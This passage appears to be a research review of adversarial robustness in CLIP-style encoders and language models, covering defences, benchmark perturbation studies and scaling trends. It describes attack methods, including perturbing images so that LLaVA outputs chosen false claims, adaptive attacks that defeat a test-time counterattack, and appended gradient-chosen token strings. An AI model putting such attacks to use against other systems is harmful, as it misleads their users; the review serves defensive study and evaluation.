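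$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f_v(x+\delta),\, t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f_v(x+\delta),\, t_k)}}.$$

The loss is low when even the worst perturbed version of a dog photograph stays closer to the dog sentence than to the others.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. The loss involves only the ImageNet sentences, so training can distort how images relate to any other sentence. The cosine also ignores the length of the image vector, which can change arbitrarily during training, although systems built on CLIP use that length. Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text. It keeps the vector of every perturbed image close to the one that the original encoder $f_v^{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean image:

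$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|f_v(x+\delta) - f_v^{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

This loss limits both how far training moves a clean image's vector and how far a perturbation can then move it. The allowed perturbations include no change at all, so the clean and perturbed images' vectors are both within $\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ of the clean image's original vector. They are at most $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ apart, which bounds $B$, the distance that had to be small for a new last layer to be robust. The guarantee covers only images with a small loss, and a low loss on ImageNet photographs doesn't ensure a low loss on satellite pictures.

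FARE and TeCoA both start from a finished CLIP model. FARE took only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained ΔCLIP against attacks from the start, on web images from a collection of about a billion. At each step, an attack perturbed the images to make them match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learned to resist it. To save computation, they used small images and only two steps of PGD for most of the training. At the end, they used larger images and more steps, and raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255.

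Test-time counterattack (TTC) leaves the weights alone. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that attacked images are oddly stable. Adding a little random noise $n$ moves their vectors less than it moves the vectors of clean images, as measured by

$$\tau = \frac{\|f_v(x+n) - f_v(x)\|}{\|f_v(x)\|}.$$

If $\tau$ is below 0.2, the defence treats the image as suspicious. It then uses a few steps of PGD to change the image so that its vector moves as far as possible from its original position, which is meant to undo the attack. Otherwise, it adds only the random noise.

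The table shows average accuracies on datasets outside the fine-tuning data. Each group of rows comes from a different study with its own datasets, CLIP version and attack, so only rows within a group are comparable. Schlarmann and colleagues used 13 datasets. The results of Wang and colleagues are averages over nine datasets that aren't variants of ImageNet. Xing and colleagues used 16 datasets and a weaker attack, ten-step PGD.

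| Datasets | Model | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | CLIP | 73.1% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 13 | TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | – | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| 13 | FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | – | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| 13 | TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | – | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| 13 | FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | – | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| 9 | CLIP | 72.7% | – | – | 0.0% |
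| 9 | TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 47.8% | – | – | 23.3% |
| 9 | FARE, trained at 4/255 | 56.6% | – | – | 23.8% |
| 9 | ΔCLIP | 73.0% | – | – | 56.3% |
| 16 | CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | – | 0.1% |
| 16 | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8% | 2.9% | – | 1.0% |
| 16 | TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.3% | 26.5% | – | 6.5% |
| 16 | FARE, trained at 1/255 | 51.0% | 20.0% | – | 1.5% |
| 16 | CLIP with TTC, 2 steps | 59.8% | 39.2% | – | – |
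| 16 | CLIP with TTC, 5 steps | 56.0% | – | – | 20.6% |

### What fine-tuning costs

In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, TeCoA trained at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered the average on the other datasets by 13 points. FARE lowered that average by about half as much. When both methods were trained at 4/255, FARE's clean accuracy was 7 points higher than TeCoA's, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 was half a point higher.

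That half point comes from PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images. The FARE encoder scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% at both attack budgets, which is what a classifier would score by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% at 4/255, so FARE's advantage at that budget is its clean accuracy.

These comparisons don't show how much of the damage comes from the attacks, since clean fine-tuning can harm CLIP too. To separate the two effects, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, once on clean images and once with TeCoA. Average clean accuracy on the 16 other datasets fell by 5.7 points with clean fine-tuning and by 21.3 with TeCoA, so most of TeCoA's drop in that experiment came from training on attacks. FARE's total drop was 10.5 points, so the objective matters as well as the data.

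The loss also appears under natural distribution shift. On ObjectNet, Wang and colleagues measured 68.9% accuracy for CLIP, 43.9% for FARE and 39.6% for TeCoA trained at 4/255, although CLIP and TeCoA were within a percentage point of each other on ImageNet. This is consistent with what Moayeri and colleagues found, but narrow fine-tuning may explain part of the loss.

### Training on attacks from the start

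ΔCLIP's result is the most encouraging in the table. It matched CLIP's average clean accuracy and kept more than three quarters of it under attacks of size 4/255. On photographs of car models, it scored 88.0% under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE. Wang and colleagues think that models fine-tuned on ImageNet overfit to that dataset, while training on varied web images produces robustness that transfers to other datasets.

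The ΔCLIP experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data variety. ΔCLIP is larger than the other models, takes larger images, learned from partly machine-written captions, and trained with a second loss for captioning. Nobody trained a copy of it without attacks. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy equals that of a smaller model, so adversarial training may still have lowered it by several points compared with an ordinary model of the same size and otherwise the same training.

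Training on broad data didn't make ΔCLIP robust in every domain. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes, it scored 5.0% under attack and 37.8% on clean images, where CLIP scored about 62%.

A robust encoder can make a larger system more robust. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the image encoder in LLaVA, which answers questions about images, without retraining the language model. They then perturbed images to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, such as false claims about vaccines, using 25 images for each sentence. With perturbations of 2/255, the attack always succeeded against the original encoder and never against a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, which also resisted every attack at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps succeeded much less often even against the original encoder, so testing with them alone would have made ordinary LLaVA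 look safer than it is.

Under attack, a model can more easily avoid producing a sentence the attacker chose than give the right answer. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Wang and colleagues found that a 4/255 attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 71.5% to 0.3% with the original encoder, from 66.4% to 30.5% with FARE and from 74.8% to 59.6% with ΔCLIP. At 16/255, attacks meant to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE and 26.7% against TeCoA. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA did better because it makes LLaVA's descriptions depend less on the image, which blocks the attacker's sentence but doesn't help the user.

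Wang and colleagues also trained LLaVA itself on attacked images. With ΔCLIP as the encoder, this added robustness, mostly against large perturbations. On VQAv2, accuracy under 8/255 attacks rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. With the original CLIP encoder, the same training produced a model that didn't work at all. This suggests that a fragile encoder gives the language model too little usable information. Similarly, adversarially training the last layer failed when the frozen layers beneath it were fragile.

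### Counterattacks and attackers who know about them

Judging by the table alone, TTC is the best defence in its group. At 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Random noise of the same size as the counterattack reached only 3.9%, so the direction of the counterattack matters. The stronger setting for 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 34.0%, a larger drop than its average suggests.

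But the attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights and didn't know that the user would alter the image. An adaptive attacker can include the counterattack in the calculation. If $\varphi(x)$ is the image after the defence has changed it, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(f_v(\varphi(x+\delta)), y\right),$$

and so finds an image that CLIP still misclassifies after the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe this attack, with a single step standing in for the full counterattack, but give no results for it.

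*ATAC* (2025) proposes a rival defence and tests both it and TTC at 4/255 against attacks designed with knowledge of how the methods work. One attack on TTC keeps the image's vector from moving much during the counterattack. Another raises both the classification loss and the distance between the two vectors. Both methods lost most of their robustness, though ATAC kept significantly more. Researchers proposing a rival defence have a reason to make TTC look weak, but anyone can check the images that a successful attack produces.

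The 20.6% in the table is therefore the accuracy against an uninformed attacker, and the accuracy against an informed one is much lower. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the approach by using several views of an image to guide the counterattack, and it also needs to be tested against an informed attacker. TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP don't have this problem in the same form, because the attacks on them already used the complete defended model.

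### When robustness provably transfers to new tasks

Two theorems give conditions under which adversarial training on some tasks produces robustness on others. Austin Watkins and colleagues proved the first in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024). They assume that all tasks can share one representation, such as the last hidden layer of a network, with a simple predictor on top for each task. They also assume that the source tasks are diverse enough that a representation that works for them under attack also works for the new task.

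Under these assumptions, adversarial training on many source tasks reduces how much data the new task needs. The source tasks together provide the data for learning the complicated representation, so the new task needs only enough data to learn its simple predictor. Even a large number of source tasks doesn't count as "diverse" if the new task needs a robust feature that none of them required.

The second theorem, from October 2026, concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies a simplified transformer whose attention layers are linear. Each task has two classes of points, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and a different random rotation is applied to both classes in each task. The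 model sees $N$ clean labelled examples and must then classify a new point that an attacker has moved by an L2 distance smaller than the length of $\mu$.

Before the rotation, the most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The most robust one has weights

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the number $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose there are two features. The first has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, but a much smaller change can reverse the second. For an attacker with a budget of 0.3, $\tau$ is about 0.40.

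| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 10 | 92.1% | 23.6% |
| Most robust | 0.72 and 0.25 | 84.9% | 76.3% |

The theorem shows that one transformer with fixed weights can approach the most robust classifier for every rotation, including those absent from training. The gap to the lowest possible error under attack shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The transformer needs at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions that help separate the classes, so at least two in this example. Adversarial training across many tasks finds suitable weights, and the new task requires no attacked examples. However, robust prediction needs more examples in the input than ordinary prediction.

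*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* also proves that ordinary training on the same tasks can't reach optimal robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In the two-feature case, more tasks would only bring the weights the model uses closer to 1 and 10. The conflict disappears if all the variances are equal, because the two sets of weights then point in the same direction.

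These tasks differ only by a rotation, so they are far more alike than photographs, satellite pictures and X-rays. The attacker changes only the point to classify, not the labelled examples. The constant in front of $1/N$ may depend on the number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show how many examples a model would need for inputs as large as images.

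## Perturbation tests of language models

The controlled experiments with extra tasks used small networks and at most 11 tasks. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, and the same model can translate, summarise, answer exam questions and write code without any change to its weights. If breadth alone made networks robust, these models should be robust, so they are a hard test of the claim that transfer doesn't guarantee robustness. Failures under small changes also matter in ordinary use, because people make typos and phrase the same request in many ways.

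### Instruction tuning and unfamiliar wording

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on many tasks, each with a written instruction such as "Pick one category for the following text". The aim is zero-shot transfer to new tasks that a user describes in words. Task collections for this training include Super-NaturalInstructions, with more than 1,600 tasks, and OPT-IML Bench, with 2,000. With instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

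*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), an early robustness test across several tasks, applied 14 adversarial attacks to the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Crowd workers checked that the altered texts were still valid examples. Language models of the time performed poorly on these examples.

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) tested reworded instructions without searching for wordings that hurt performance. The researchers asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for benchmark tasks, then compared these with instructions the models had seen in training. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and the average over MMLU and three groups of tasks from the BIG-bench Lite benchmark.

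| Model | Average: familiar instructions | Average: new instructions | MMLU: familiar | MMLU: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 41.9% | 39.7% |
| T0++ (11B) | 52.6% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 47.8% | 47.0% |

New instructions lowered every model's average, by 3.8 points overall. The paper's text gives larger drops that don't match its table: more than 5 points across models and 6.9 for the largest Flan-T5. Some individual drops were severe, such as Alpaca-7B's fall from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories.

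MMLU scores barely changed, and Sun and colleagues think this is because the students' instructions for it resembled those from training. In Flan-T5-11B, the internal representations of new instructions and those from training were closer together for MMLU than for the other tasks. The same model did better with an instruction from training for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. Its success on new tasks therefore depended partly on wording from its training data, much as CLIP's success on sketches depended on the sketches in its own.

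Newer models handle rewording better. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Three of the changes were paraphrases of the question. The most harmful of these lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 points for six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. But GPT-4o wrote these paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier for other models. The graduate students' instructions were probably more varied.

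### Correct answers that the scoring misses

Part of the sensitivity in older tests came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. They used traditional methods, which either extract an answer from the text by rule or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. They also had another language model judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

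On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the traditional score of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the model judge. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which must be an error, because 12 scores with that range can't have so small a standard deviation.) Traditional rule-based scoring was about as stable as the model judge on the MATH benchmark, where the scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

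Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their check with human graders supports this for average accuracy but not for individual questions. The graders marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though decoding was deterministic. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, this figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes if about as many answers become right as become wrong.

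The same scoring problem probably affects some of the largest drops in Brittlebench. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so confusion about the questions can't fully explain a score of 10.7%. The scoring program accepts only a letter inside a prescribed tag, and many responses probably lacked that tag. This is a real failure for software that requires the tag, but it isn't evidence that quotation marks impair the model's knowledge of science or law.

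### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors come from hard questions or from unlucky wordings. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues set $Y_{ij} = 1$ if a model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and $Y_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. They then split the variance of $Y$:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\right)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\right]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

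The difficulty term is large when a model gets some questions right under nearly every wording and others wrong under nearly every wording. The wording term is large when the same question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose two models each answer ten questions in ten wordings:

| Model | Pattern of answers | Accuracy | Difficulty variance | Wording variance | Questions right under all ten wordings |
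|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight questions always right, two always wrong | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 80% |
| B | Every question right in eight of its ten wordings | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |

Both models have the same average accuracy, but a tester who may choose the wording can make Model B fail on every question.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It also accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

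These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each question only once per wording, so an answer that would have varied anyway counts as sensitivity to wording. The shares also don't measure how many errors a model makes. A model with 99% accuracy could have a share close to 100% if its few errors were scattered across wordings.

GPT-5's results suggest that something besides wording affected its accuracy, which fell by 3.6 to 5.7 points with each of ten quite different changes, from extra spaces around punctuation to a request to adopt a persona. Such similar drops could come from some other difference between the original run and all the later ones, which repeated runs would have revealed.

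### Three tests with typos

The findings of the 2026 studies conflict most on typos. Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 50% chance of a typo but left equations unchanged. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in their main tests, either by substituting a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. They used four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

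In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) generated 5,673 altered versions from 100 GSM8K problems, varying the kind and strength of the changes. Automatic checks removed 1,200 of them, mainly to ensure that the numbers and the correct answer stayed the same. The study's scores under noise give more weight to versions with larger changes.

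| Study | Model | Clean | With typos or similar noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring keys | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring keys | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% |
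| Golsefid | o4-mini | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Golsefid | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Golsefid | GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Golsefid | Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 47.2% |

The two strongest models Golsefid tested were also robust to paraphrasing, changes of format, irrelevant sentences and extra background text, none of which lowered either model's score by more than 3 points. GPT-4o-mini was robust to paraphrasing, but its score fell to 68.3% when the problem contained irrelevant sentences.

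Zhu and colleagues trace much of the damage from typos to how language models split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A misspelling such as "porblem" may look trivial to a person, but it can split a familiar word into several unusual fragments. In a regression on 4,160 examples, an increase of one standard deviation in this splitting roughly doubled the odds that a correct answer became wrong. Inserting fillers such as "um" also adds tokens, but common ones, and it left accuracy almost unchanged.

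Word splitting can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of text-scanning software, which split words even more than swapped letters did. Yet these errors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce fragments the model has seen before.

### Changes that alter the task

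A typo in a number can change a problem's correct answer. If 48 apples become 84, a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not exclude numbers from their letter swaps. Among GSM8K problems that the four smaller models had solved in their original form, swaps that hit a number made 77% of the answers wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps missed the numbers. The 33% is evidence of sensitivity to surface changes, but the 77% also reflects problems whose correct answer had changed. A spelling checker cannot repair such an error because the altered number still looks valid.

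This explains part of the disagreement with Golsefid, whose checks preserved the numbers. On GSM8K, swapped characters lowered the score of GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning by 15 points, while neighbouring-key typos lowered it by only 4, so the two studies have similar results for that kind of typo. Neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score more on BoolQ and PIQA, but Golsefid tested only mathematics. Golsefid's filter may also make models look more robust than they are. A language model did much of the checking, so it may have rejected texts that were too garbled for a language model but still readable to a person.

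Brittlebench includes a clearer case of a perturbation that changes the task. On HumanEval, which asks models to complete computer programs, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, which then couldn't run. A space inside a name changes its meaning in code, so splitting words there isn't a surface perturbation. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed for the original answer.

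Golsefid also included changes that test something other than tolerance of noise. Every model did worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, with o4-mini falling to 87.1%. It is debatable whether the original answer is still right when the prompt tells the model to ignore the problem. Another set of questions had impossible premises, and the correct response was to point this out. Three of the four models did so only 7% to 8% of the time, but the weakest model, Phi-4-mini, did so 47% of the time.

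### How much scoring and model choice explain

Differences in scoring probably explain another part of the disagreement. Golsefid's program accepts several answer formats and otherwise takes the last number in the response. In Brittlebench, Llama-3.3-70B solved only 53.8% of unmodified GSM8K problems, but it solved 92% and 95% in two samples that Zhu and colleagues used. Adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase raised the Brittlebench score to 65.6%. The prompt format or the extraction of answers must have lowered the model's score, so a change in the score doesn't necessarily reflect a change in mathematical ability.

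Claude Opus 4.5's results support the same conclusion. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which their program couldn't extract an answer. The model's accuracy on unaltered text was 92.0% in this analysis, and typos, missing short words and extra spaces lowered it by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The two analyses aren't directly comparable, because the separate one pools all the questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight.

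The choice of model affects the results within each study but doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Phi-4-mini lost 25 points to noise in Golsefid's tests, while o4-mini lost nothing. But GPT-5.4 is newer than o4-mini and still lost 9 points in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Typo density doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 4 points with typos in about half the words. The best-supported explanation is a combination of different tasks, unprotected numbers and stricter scoring. Settling the question would require running the same models on the same altered texts.

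### Extended reasoning

Many recent models can reason at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and at a high setting, on 100 examples from each benchmark. Perturbations caused larger losses with reasoning on, although reasoning might be expected to help a model recover the intended text.

| Benchmark | No reasoning: clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters | High reasoning: clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
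|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

With neighbouring-key typos, the average drop was 14.8 points with reasoning and 9.3 without it. This 5.5-point difference is weak evidence that reasoning increases the drop, because its standard error would be about 3.5 points if the four averages varied independently. Using the same questions in each condition would reduce that error. Much of the difference came from HellaSwag, and on PIQA reasoning halved the drop.

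A prompt can cause a larger drop in accuracy and still give higher accuracy on the altered text. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer GSM8K problems directly, its accuracy fell from 42% on clean text to 40% on text with swapped letters. When they asked it to write out its steps, its accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

Other studies found that reasoning helps or at least does no harm. Romanou and colleagues found that written steps reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Golsefid's most robust model, o4-mini, was the one designed for reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a different ability by inserting errors into the reasoning steps while leaving the question intact.

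### What a consistency score measures

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy questions in families of four, tested the newest models in these comparisons. The five best models averaged about 97% on single tries, but 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to every question in a family.

Simple probability accounts for most of such a gap. A model that answers each of five independent questions correctly 97% of the time gets all five right with probability

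$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86.$$

Any five questions of the same difficulty would produce the same fall from 97% to 86%, so the fall doesn't have to mean that repetition or rewording confused the model.

The test required 16 correct answers, not five. If all 16 were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would succeed only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the time. The best models did much better because they usually gave equally good answers each time they saw the same question.

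Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. One wrong answer in six lowers that chance to a third. The table shows the average of this measure over single questions and a prediction for four unrelated questions, which is that average raised to the fourth power.

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Predicted for four unrelated questions | Measured for families |
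|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

The measured scores were only 2 to 3 points higher than the predictions, so close variants of a question were no harder to answer consistently than unrelated questions of the same difficulty. But a correct answer to one question was weak evidence that the model could answer its near copies. Most families with any error had errors on only one of their four questions. If each model had either mastered or lacked the skill behind each family, its errors would have been concentrated in the same families, and the family scores would have been close to the single-question scores.

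The selection of questions probably contributed to this. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it, and later tended to drop the variant that models found easiest. Each question had to cause errors on its own, which favours questions with individual traps. The scores therefore don't estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions.

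Kelly and colleagues had four people try each original question and kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Individual accuracy on those questions was 90.8%. At that accuracy, a person given one try at each of four independent questions would get all four right about 68% of the time. Nobody tested people on complete families, so there is no measured human score to compare with the models' 85.8%.

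Most of the errors were visual and had little to do with wording. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it labelled 73% of them as errors of visual perception. A second model labelled 72% that way. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high improved its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

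About 8% of the wrong answers came from undersensitivity. The model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the condition that mattered, or it accepted a false premise. A robust model has to ignore changes that don't affect the answer and notice small ones that do. Tests that use only meaning-preserving changes can't detect a model that ignores both kinds of change.

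### Random changes and searched ones

Only *Adversarial GLUE* used attacks that search for harmful changes. Zhu and colleagues chose words and characters at random, so their results estimate the harm from ordinary typing errors, not from the most harmful typo for each question. Romanou and colleagues reported the most harmful change in each group, but they applied the same kind of change to every question instead of finding the worst version of each question. Even a limited search can find much more harmful changes. When Romanou and colleagues combined changes in pairs, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did.

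Humanity's First Exam falls between random testing and an attack. It uses questions that were chosen because they had fooled earlier models, but 16 of the 18 models it tested came out after the questions were written. An attacker who could query one of those newer models could look for failures specific to it.

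## Scaling studies: model size, data and computation

Larger models and models trained on more data usually transfer better. Scaling studies test whether they also become harder to attack. Researchers hold the attack fixed, vary one resource, such as the number of parameters, and fit a curve to the results. Often the curve is a power law,

$$y = aN^b,$$

where $N$ is the resource and $y$ is the quantity measured. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $b$. If attack success followed such a law with $b = -0.3$, an attack would fool a model ten times as large half as often.

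Holding the attack fixed can mean giving the attacker the same number of steps or the same amount of computation. These differ because every step runs the model under attack, and a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much computation to run. A larger model can therefore take more computation to attack without being harder to fool.

### Size on its own

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers for six tasks. The models had to detect spam, recognise positive film reviews, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. Most of the tests used the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and some used Qwen2.5.

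The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to append to the text. The added string is usually nonsense and, unlike faint pixel noise, plainly visible, but it doesn't change the correct label. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unmodified emails correctly, so ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of how the models would differ under attack.

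In the Pythia family, larger models took more attack steps to reach a given success rate, but the number of steps was similar across Qwen2.5 models. Larger Qwen2.5 models took more compute to attack mainly because each step required more.

### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds than smaller ones but used more computation.

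Comparing the models round by round favours the larger ones. Training attacks grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's full run, which lasted 5 rounds for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest. By round 5, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks and the smallest against attacks of about 13 steps. These stronger attacks may explain some of the larger models' faster progress.

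Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data under a preregistered plan. The computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model with ten times the parameters would need about four times the computation to defend. It would need ten times the computation to pretrain, because every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so defence takes less computation relative to pretraining as models grow. Canale cautions that the training recipe varied with size and that the result doesn't extend to current frontier models.

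Larger models' robustness also carried over better to a changed attack. After training against text added at the end of the input, larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the text 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably withstood text inserted at the beginning.

### Attack cost and defence cost

A spam classifier shows how the two costs compare. Pretraining the largest Pythia model took about $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Howe and colleagues report that an attack costing a millionth of pretraining succeeded on 50% of emails before adversarial training. Adversarial training that cost 0.001% of pretraining lowered this to under 10%. For a model of that size, the costs are:

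| | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, once | $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.001% |
| Attack, per email | $2.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.0001% |

The defender trains the model once, using as much computation as an attacker uses on ten emails. Before the training, ten attempts would have produced about five successes, and afterwards fewer than one on average. The computation an attacker needs per success therefore rose at least fivefold.

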